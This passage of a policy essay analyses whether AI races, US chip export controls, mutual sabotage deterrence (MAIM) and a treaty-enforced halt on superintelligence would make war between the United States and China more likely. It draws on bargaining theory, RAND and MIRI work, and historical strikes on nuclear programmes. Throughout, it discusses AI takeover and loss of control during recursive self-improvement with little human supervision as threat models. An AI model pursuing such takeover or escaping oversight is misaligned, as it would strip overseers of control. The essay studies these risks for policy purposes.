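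Concern about AI takeover is not the main reason for either policy. American officials justify the chip controls by the military uses of AI, and would probably have imposed them even if nobody had worried about takeover. Any added danger of war therefore counts against AI safety work only to the extent that safety arguments tightened the controls or made a national project more likely.

### Why a state that is falling behind might fight

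*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that, because war is costly, two rational states can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fight is the commitment problem, the worry described earlier that a rival will break its promises once it is stronger. We can illustrate with numbers when this problem leads to war.

Suppose a leader and a follower dispute something worth 100 points to each, such as influence over a region. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 10 points from the war itself. Fighting is therefore worth 40 points to each side (half of 100, minus 10). Many divisions would give each side more than 40 points, and both sides would prefer any of these to war.

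Now suppose that the leader will have superintelligence in a year, and that the follower's chance of winning a war will then be only 5%. The leader can promise to keep sharing equally, and both sides would prefer that to fighting now. But the follower would then expect to lose more than it gained from a war, so it would have to accept whatever it was offered.

The leader could try to compensate the follower in advance, but it can hand over only what the prize yields before the balance of power shifts. If that is 10 of the 100 points, the follower must choose between fighting now and taking those 10 points plus whatever it can secure of the remaining 90 next year, when it is weaker.

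| Follower's chance of winning next year | Value to the follower of waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 45 | 40 |
| 45% | 40.5 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 40 |

In the middle row, war next year would be worth 30.5 points to the follower (45% of 90, minus 10), and the advance payment is just enough to make up the difference. In the last row, no payment is large enough. So the danger comes from a large and sudden shift, and a lead that grows slowly need not cause a war. AI that rapidly improves itself would produce a sudden shift, and that is also when Aschenbrenner most wanted the United States to have time to spare.

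Fearon's other explanation for war is private information. Each side knows its own strength and has reasons to exaggerate or hide it, so both may expect to win. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. Private information may matter more with AI than with older weapons, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot measure a model's capabilities.

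The example assumes that fighting would permanently decide which country leads in AI. If an attack only set the leader's project back by six months, the follower would suffer the losses of a war and soon face the same problem again. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a strike or sabotage could stop an AI programme for long.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to a national superintelligence project. Its supporters believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both things should expect the project to invite an attack. China would see the project as a threat to its survival and might hope to destroy American data centres and chip plants with cyberattacks, conventional missiles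 or even small nuclear weapons, without setting off an all-out war. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They think a country could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. The first is that its rivals don't grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then it would have nobody to race against. The second is that it keeps the project secret, which they think unlikely given the electricity, construction, chips and staff involved. The third is that its rivals believe they still have a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that any country that paused for safety would risk losing.

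The last condition most weakens the safety case for a lead, because a lead long enough to be useful may also be long enough to provoke an attack. The project can keep its lead only if it stops Chinese spies from stealing its results, but stopping them gives China more reason to use force.

Gradual AI progress may still offer a way out. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up. If AI's military effects arrived slowly, a lead of some months would resemble the middle row of the table. It would give the leader some time for testing without making peace worthless to China. But it would not give the United States the power to dictate a safety regime, which is the second half of Aschenbrenner's plan.

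Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better if neither raced. They call this a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses the last two figures, but the text makes the intention clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than one in nine.

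That low threshold depends on valuing sole possession of superintelligence at only 2 points. If it were worth 9, the state would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Supporters of a national project who think the United States could control superintelligence might well put the figure above 10. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy.

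### Would China attack?

States have sometimes attacked to stop a rival's weapons programme, as Israel did when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. But the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons is far riskier.

Rendall and colleagues include the risk of war among their main objections to a race, yet they give several reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk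 of nuclear war to avoid a strategic setback. They think preventive war would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans develop advanced AI first, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use. A preventive attack would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt that the American government could control a system built by a private company. A national project would remove that doubt and make espionage harder, so it might weaken two of China's reasons not to attack.

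Fearon, writing in the same volume thirty years after his article on war, doubts that losing the race would leave China defenceless. To cancel China's nuclear deterrent, the United States would have to destroy all of China's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store, using thousands of components that nobody could test together in advance. If the strike needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, it would have only about a 37% chance of completing them all. China could also add decoys, and if missile defences improved it could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in. Fearon points out that North Korea is tiny and poor compared with its enemies, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If he is right, the follower's prospects never get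 as bad as the last row of the table, and it has little reason to start a preventive war.

This argument seems strong for AI that resembles today's systems or improves on them moderately. It is weaker for superintelligence. Fearon partly concedes this, saying he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders or officers. Rendall and his colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

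People who fear AI takeover cannot easily rely on Fearon's argument. Many of them think a misaligned superintelligence could overpower every government, including the nuclear-armed ones. If so, an obedient superintelligence could presumably do the same for its owner, and China would have good reason to fear an American one. To fear takeover without accepting that China has this reason, someone would have to expect takeover to happen without force, for example because people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back.

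Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Mueller stresses that a government may attack because it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. The measures that would restore deterrence carry dangers too. Programming missiles to need no contact after launch protects them from hackers, but it also means nobody can call them back.

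The leader could try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might credibly commit not to exploit a decisive advantage over its adversaries. If those adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and that it wanted to use it against them, a credible promise would be difficult and might need technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, which the paper describes as more realistic, modest reassurance could be enough to keep them from attacking. This fits the bargaining example, where a follower that sees only a moderate chance of the last row can accept a smaller guarantee. But the reassurance would have to come before a rapid advance removed the uncertainty.

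### Whether speed would help

Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND volume, thinks by contrast that the most dangerous time is the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition would shorten this period. Advanced AI might then help governments predict how others would react to a threat or a blockade, so that misunderstandings caused fewer crises.

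Kreps's proposal addresses only one of the two causes of war that Fearon identified. Better information helps states that misjudge each other's strength, but not a state that correctly sees its rival about to become overwhelmingly powerful. A faster shift in power makes that state's position worse. Kreps also assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and the size of data centres, much of which a guarded national project would hide. Her argument therefore supports fast, open development rather than a Manhattan Project.

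She expected the transition to take 15 to 30 years, but Rendall and his colleagues report that many people now expect artificial general intelligence within a decade. A shorter wait means less of the ambiguity she fears, but also less time to agree on what governments should disclose. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop hotlines, treaties and shared ideas about deterrence, but AI could change the military balance within months.

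### Is China racing at all?

The case for staying ahead of China is much weaker if China isn't trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that it is, at least in public, and none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation, do much of the lobbying.

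Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build superintelligence. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a plan to reach it, with over $53 billion of investment. The Indian Express also reports a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. This shows that Chinese companies badly want computing power, but not that their government has decided to race. When Nvidia's H200 became available again, Chinese regulators considered limiting imports and requiring buyers to invest in Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware. A government racing to build superintelligence would more likely have bought every chip it could. China seems to care more about not depending on the United States than about reaching superintelligence first.

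If that is right, an American project meant to win a race with China could start one. China would be slow to see a threat, which lowers the chance of an early attack. But it would also have made no preparations, and might react more abruptly once it understood how far behind it was.

### Chip controls and Taiwan

Export controls could also contribute to a war over Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues say that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. They do not examine the effect of the controls, which could make war more or less likely.

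Export controls may make an attack on Taiwan more attractive by leaving China with less to lose. A war would probably stop production at TSMC. This would hurt Chinese companies if they depended on its AI chips, but if controls already prevent them from buying those chips, most of the damage would fall on the United States and its allies. A Chinese government that feared an American lead in AI could therefore cut off America's supply of new chips by attacking Taiwan, which it already wants to control, without attacking American territory. Capturing the factories intact would be less useful, because they need machines from the Netherlands and materials, software and engineers from several other countries.

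On the other hand, a shortage of AI chips may leave China's armed forces weaker and its leaders less confident of winning. And the controls cover only advanced AI chips, so Chinese manufacturers still use large numbers of other Taiwanese chips, which they would lose in a war.

Tight chip export controls may reduce the danger of war for some years by holding back China's military use of AI, but increase it afterwards, because they probably lead China to make its own advanced processors sooner. China's efforts to do so intensified after the first controls in 2022, and American officials apparently hoped that selling it the H200 would slow them. If those efforts succeed, China will no longer need Taiwan's chips, and it could then accept the loss of TSMC's factories with little harm to itself.

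The 1941 oil embargo on Japan is the usual historical warning. In July of that year, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from America and had reserves for perhaps two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On one reading, the embargo made Japan's leaders choose between fighting soon and losing the ability to fight. On another, they had already chosen conquest, and the embargo affected when the war came more than whether it came. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, the embargo was a response to a further advance, and Japan might have got the oil back by giving up territory, which its leaders refused to do.

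Most of the differences between the two cases make war less likely today. A navy burns its oil, whereas the chips a company already owns keep working. Japan could use captured oilfields, but China could not run captured chip factories for long. China also has its own chipmakers, and the United States has loosened its controls as well as tightened them. Above all, both countries have nuclear weapons. But Chinese leaders could still feel that they face a deadline, as Japan's did. If they came to believe that a few more years without the best chips would leave them permanently at America's mercy, they would face a choice like Japan's. Their public response does not suggest that they believe this. After the November rules, the foreign ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to dpa-AFX.

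Current evidence suggests that a secret national project that seemed close to superintelligence would be much more provocative than the chip controls, which are partial and easy to evade. But evasion also makes the controls less useful for safety. If Chinese developers can train on smuggled or rented chips, the controls still do diplomatic damage but give the United States a shorter lead.

### Evidence that would distinguish these views

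If the safety argument for a lead is right, a developer that is clearly ahead will sometimes delay a system because it can do so without losing its lead. If leading developers never delay, or delay only after an accident, the lead has no safety benefit to weigh against the risk of war.

If China were racing, its government would probably gather chips and researchers into one programme, stop its companies from publishing their best models, and buy as much foreign hardware as it could. Chinese companies still publish leading models for anyone to download. If they suddenly stopped, that would be a warning sign, though the reason might be commercial.

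China's reaction to a large, public advance in American AI would help show whether Fearon's account or Katzke and Futerman's is more accurate. If China built more submarines, mobile launchers and protected command systems, that would support Fearon's. If its officials began to describe American data centres as military targets, or named a level of AI capability that they would not tolerate, that would support Katzke and Futerman's. China's current nuclear build-up is weak evidence for either account because it has other causes. China's reaction would also test Kreps's view, since she would expect clear evidence of American capabilities to calm Chinese leaders, while the commitment problem implies that it could alarm them.

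If US chip controls provoke Chinese military pressure on Taiwan, that pressure should rise when the United States tightens the controls and fall when it loosens them. So far, political events seem to explain the timing better. China held large exercises around the island in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited and two months before the first broad chip controls, and again in May 2024, after a new Taiwanese president took office.

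## Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

A state that feared a rival's superintelligence could sabotage the project without going to war. It could corrupt the rival's software, bribe its engineers or cut the power to its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the prospect of such sabotage could keep any state from making a bid for AI dominance. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

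### How sabotage could prevent both takeover and war

The threat is mainly to sabotage an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out recursion because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and because developers would be most likely to lose control during one, since humans would supervise so little of the work. A government that expected its rivals to sabotage a recursion might never start one. AI would then advance more slowly, which leaves more time for alignment, and no state would face the sudden loss of power that makes preventive war attractive.

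States would begin with small, deniable acts, first spying on a rival's AI project and then secretly degrading its training runs. Next they would attack the project openly with cyberweapons. They would bomb data centres only if that failed, and the most extreme step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any point.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several safeguards to keep sabotage from escalating. States should tell one another in advance which projects would provoke which response. They should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and accept inspections, so that rivals don't attack a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They should also avoid fortifying their AI projects too heavily, since a frightened rival that couldn't sabotage a project might have no option except war.

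### Would a rival know when to act?

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger. A state can own thousands of warheads for decades, and its rivals will retaliate only if it launches them. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent of a launch. A developer can hand a little more of its research to AI systems each month, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a model built to be better at programming will usually also be better at AI research. This would make it hard for a government to forbid advances in AI research ability without also forbidding advances in programming ability.

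Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid and can easily refrain. An AI company approaches a rival's red line through its ordinary work, and may have no idea when a foreign government will find its progress intolerable.

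A dash to superintelligence is also harder to detect than a missile launch, which satellites and radar pick up within minutes, though they have sometimes given false alarms. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how intelligence agencies could either raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, and set off an unnecessary attack. Or they might count chips correctly but miss a new algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

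How much this matters depends on how fast a recursion would go. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, months or years would pass between its start and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. MIRI thinks it could happen too quickly for anyone to identify and stop. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. But MIRI points out that without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

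Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. That is partly right, because a government that can't see what its rivals are doing would be nervous anyway. But a government that has been told its data centres are targets has another reason to hide them.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

To stop an AI project from starting again, a saboteur must destroy every copy of its model or leave it with too few working chips. A nuclear power, by contrast, can inflict terrible damage with only a few surviving warheads. MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier version of a model if someone corrupts it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games on AI that MIRI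 describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which continued at a slower pace.

Today's data centres are arguably vulnerable because they are enormous, give off too much heat to bury easily, and depend on fragile supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja think protecting them would delay a developer so much that it would fall behind. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. These claims are compatible, since a few sites may be easy to damage even if a whole national industry is not.

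The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if the sabotage would probably work. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 points, the project costs 5, and holding back is worth 0. If sabotage only stops the project, the state should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 95% chance of working. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes a similar objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

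Now suppose that successful sabotage also brings a wider conflict that leaves the state another 100 points worse off. The threshold falls from 95% to about 48%. The threat is much more effective, but only because it now includes something like war, which would also hurt the state making the threat. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without numbers, arguing that if sabotage can only delay a rival, the threat has to rely on broader punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

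Hendrycks and Khoja say the policy would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. Sabotage would slow it down and force it to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But how much a delay reduces takeover risk depends on how developers respond. A team that lost three months to sabotage might skip safety tests to catch up.

### Would the target hit back?

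Mutual assured destruction keeps the peace as long as both sides do nothing, but under MAIM, a state whose rival ignores its warning has to attack first or abandon its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say that critics wrongly judge their proposal by the standards of retaliatory deterrence. They argue that because the attack comes first, it doesn't matter whether the saboteur can survive a counterattack or the victim can identify the saboteur.

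But the victim's response determines whether sabotage leads to war. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A saboteur could hide its identity to avoid retaliation, but then the victim would not know whose demands to meet and might blame the wrong country.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three broad ways a state can avert attacks on its AI projects: protecting them, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. MAIM relies on reassurance through transparency and would have states forgo much of the protection. A government that rejected this bargain would probably harden its data centres and threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe this alternative as risky for the United States, but not obviously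 riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

### From a failed cyberattack to a missile strike

Imagine that Chinese intelligence reports that an American company has begun using AI to recursively improve its AI. Chinese hackers corrupt the training run, but the engineers notice and lose only two weeks of work. The confrontation could end here, because both governments have long tolerated each other's hacking, and China might decide that it had misjudged the project. The US government could also end it by halting the run or letting inspectors in. Instead, it moves the work to a guarded site and cuts off outside access, which leaves China knowing less about the project and with more reason to worry.

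Next, China pays criminals to destroy the site's power supply, and several workers die. Both governments could still pretend that it was an ordinary crime, but if American investigators publish the evidence, the president will face pressure to respond, perhaps by disabling Chinese data centres. China then threatens a missile strike unless the project stops. A mutual pause could end the crisis. Delaney says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But he also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so American leaders may think it is bluffing.

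The most dangerous moment would come if China fired its long-range missiles. Delaney believes the United States could not tell before they landed whether they carried conventional or nuclear warheads. American leaders would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether to wait for the impact. China could reduce the danger by announcing the target and firing only one or two missiles, and the announcement would be easier to believe if the target were a remote data centre. If the Americans waited, they could still limit their response to a similar target in China. If they fired back at launch sites that also held nuclear missiles, China might fear losing its nuclear deterrent, and there would be few opportunities left to stop the escalation.

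A war that began this way would probably be fought mostly with existing weapons and leave survivors. However, a stalemate in which both sides kept sabotaging each other could last for years and give them reason to develop deadlier weapons.

### How much of the danger would the proposal add?

Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM mixes a prediction with a recommendation. The distinction matters here because sabotage that would happen anyway does not count as the recommendation backfiring. Hendrycks and Khoja think their recommendation would make such sabotage less dangerous, because states would act within known limits instead of improvising attacks.

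Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of the outcome MAIM predicts, and about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively but the United States does not back down. The second outcome would be a prolonged confrontation but not necessarily a war, because the United States might absorb the attacks and carry on underground.

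Formal models offer little reassurance. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a single encounter between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so in this model sabotage is carried out, not just threatened. The paper then models repeated encounters too, because a single encounter leaves out the threats and rewards that can sustain cooperation when the same two states meet repeatedly. A forum essay, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, claims that MAIM has no stable equilibrium.

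The alternatives published in 2026 are mostly meant to make sabotage pointless. Mazarr (2026) expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the other. He thinks a policy of threatening attacks under those conditions would create the crisis it was meant to prevent. He and his RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, to watch each other closely, to avoid falling far behind, and to become more resilient, partly by dispersing and fortifying data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry resilient, as well as building defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

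Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued against this kind of fortification, because an opaque and heavily protected race would invite panic. Who is right depends mainly on how fast AI progresses. If progress is gradual, fortified data centres remove a temptation to attack and cause little alarm. If recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive advantage within months, the same fortifications would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Fortification also does less to reduce takeover risk, because Frelinger and Mueller do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress, whereas MAIM would slow it to allow more time for alignment.

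MIRI would keep the threat of sabotage but move the red line much earlier, to when a rival makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centres, both of which outsiders can see. That would turn deterrence into a halt on advanced AI. It would also raise the separate question of force authorised by a treaty.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when the two countries' foreign policies diverged, and when the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic. The dataset is more useful for understanding motives than consequences. Most of the actual attacks came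 during wars already under way, so it is hard to tell what retaliation or escalation they caused.

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is an exception. The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq, which was busy fighting Iran, did not strike back at the time. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on interviews with Iraqi scientists to argue that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined and secret weapons programme. After losing a facility that inspectors could see, Iraq moved to methods hidden from them. An AI developer could likewise respond to sabotage by continuing in secret and with more determination.

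Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but gave warning before it attacked an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. Even after a successful raid, the attackers did not know how much time they had gained. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

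The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, on a much larger scale and with aims beyond the nuclear programme, and killed Iran's supreme leader. This time Iran also fired on Gulf states that host American forces and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Its restraint in 2025 was not a reliable guide to how it would respond once the regime's survival was at stake. Past restraint may be similarly unreliable as a guide to how a government would respond if it believed it was about to be permanently dominated, or if it had staked its future on superintelligence.

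These cases are weak evidence about attacks between nuclear powers, because the attackers chose targets that could not do comparable damage in return. Neither Iraq nor Iran could destroy American or Israeli cities with nuclear weapons. A closer parallel suggests that states are more cautious when the target has nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their border conflict in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not attack them. Still, an attack on a nuclear power's most sensitive equipment need not lead to a nuclear response. When Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, Russia retaliated with conventional weapons. But the two countries were already at war, and Ukraine was not about to acquire the means to dominate Russia.

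India and Pakistan, which feared each other's nuclear programmes in the 1980s, chose something closer to Mazarr's approach. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992, despite fighting several times in that period.

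## An international halt enforced by force

Supporters of an international halt want governments to agree by treaty on a level of AI that nobody may build, rather than have each state judge for itself when a rival's project has gone too far, as under MAIM. Governments would inspect one another for violations and, as a last resort, use force against anyone who went ahead. The best-known supporters say openly that this could cause a war, and they think the danger is worth accepting.

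### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the idea in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article in *Time*. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years, and that a mistake on the first attempt would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved.

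Under the proposal, governments would also track every GPU, the type of processor used to train AI. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of them, the others would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats would make clear that preventing extinction from AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to prevent large training runs.

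Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy was likely to cause. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons and still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant that the coalition should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He granted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, so attacking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He also said that he did not expect governments to do any of this, and that he expected everyone to die.

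Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that treaty members may have to use military force against a country determined to press ahead. They think saving humanity would justify limited strikes, or even war if that country chose to escalate. But they expect most governments to want the ban for their own survival. They point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of the rest of the world but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die.

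### What the treaty would say

In November 2025, MIRI published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its 15 articles are modelled on arms-control treaties and limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would have to disclose its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could carry out smaller runs freely. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

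Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth) and move it to a site open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 16 could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. At that speed, it would need about two years to reach the banned level.

The draft also bans research into better general-purpose AI algorithms and more efficient chips. Without that ban, the limits on computing power would soon do little to restrict what AI can do. Each year, developers have needed only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of ability. After five more years at that rate, a permitted cluster of 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 chips today. To enforce the research ban, the United States and China would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations,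 and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

The two countries would govern the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and other states could join the council later. Countries outside the agreement could not own large clusters or the equipment to make AI chips. Members would pressure them with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could appeal to the UN Security Council.

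If these measures failed, or if there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. A member could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it afterwards if it started a dangerous project.

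### Would a halt make war more likely at all?

MIRI researchers think a halt would carry less danger of war than the alternatives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the danger of four outcomes under each. The "light touch" response leaves development mostly to private companies, and the "lock-in" outcome is a lasting harmful regime, such as a global dictatorship.

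| Response to advanced AI | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

If these ratings are right, a halt involves no trade-off and is what Wiener calls risk-superior. However, the ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who strongly favour a halt.

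The low rating for war also assumes that the great powers have agreed to stop. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war from threats of sabotage as high, yet the draft agreement would allow its members to do much the same things to a country that refuses. A halt could well be safer than a race if all the great powers accept it, since each would know that its rivals had stopped too, but one that some great powers impose on another is closer to the bottom row of the table. The ratings leave out the years of negotiation before a halt, when some governments might rush to finish their projects.

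### The case for ranking AI above nuclear war

Yudkowsky's ranking depends on the assumptions that AI would very likely kill everyone if nobody stopped it, that humanity would likely survive a nuclear war, and that enforcement would prevent superintelligence.

Many critics reject Yudkowsky's view of how likely AI is to kill everyone. In a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a reader who put the risk at about 1% wrote that almost everyone would call the proposals deranged at that level, while everyone would support them at 50% or more. Another reader answered that 1% of eight billion people is still 80 million deaths. Scher and colleagues use a lower figure than Yudkowsky, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI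 better than humans at all tasks would have an extremely bad outcome. Redwood's view that most takeovers would leave survivors also implies a lower chance of extinction.

Scher and colleagues also say that humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, including war. The evidence on today's arsenals supports their claim about war. A halt might make a war less lethal by preventing AI from designing new weapons, though biologists could still create dangerous organisms without AI. But a war that humanity survives could still kill billions of people, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today need not agree that preventing extinction comes first.

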